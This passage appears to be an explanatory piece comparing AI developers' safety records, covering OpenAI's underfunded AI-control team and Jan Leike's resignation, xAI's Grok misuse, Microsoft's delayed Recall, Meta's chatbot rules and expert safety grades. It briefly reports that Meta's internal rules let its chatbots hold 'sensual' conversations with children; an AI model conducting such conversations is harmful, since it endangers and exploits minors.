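OpenAI's history supports the view that young companies take more risks. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. The team got about 1% to 2%, according to New Yorker reporting summarised by Tech Brew. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over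 AI safety*).

Other young developers differ widely. Anthropic delayed its training though no new incident forced it to. Musk's xAI had to restrict its Grok chatbot in January 2026 after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children.

The established companies' records are mixed too. In 2024 Microsoft postponed Recall, a feature that kept a searchable record of everything on a user's screen, after security researchers showed that a thief could easily read that record. The delay was sensible, but Microsoft had announced the feature before dealing with an obvious danger. In 2025 Reuters found that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and removed the passages that allowed this.

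In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, published an expert panel's grades for developers' safety practices. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while Meta and xAI each got a D. These grades don't suggest that established companies are safer as a group, though they reflect the panel's opinions, and companies got credit for publishing their policies.

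Counting known failures wouldn't show which companies deploy AI more safely. ChatGPT has far more users than most of its competitors, so it has more chances to fail in public, and a developer that investigates its own mistakes will look worse than one that doesn't. A fair comparison would need the rate of serious failures per use, from companies that all had to report them in the same way.
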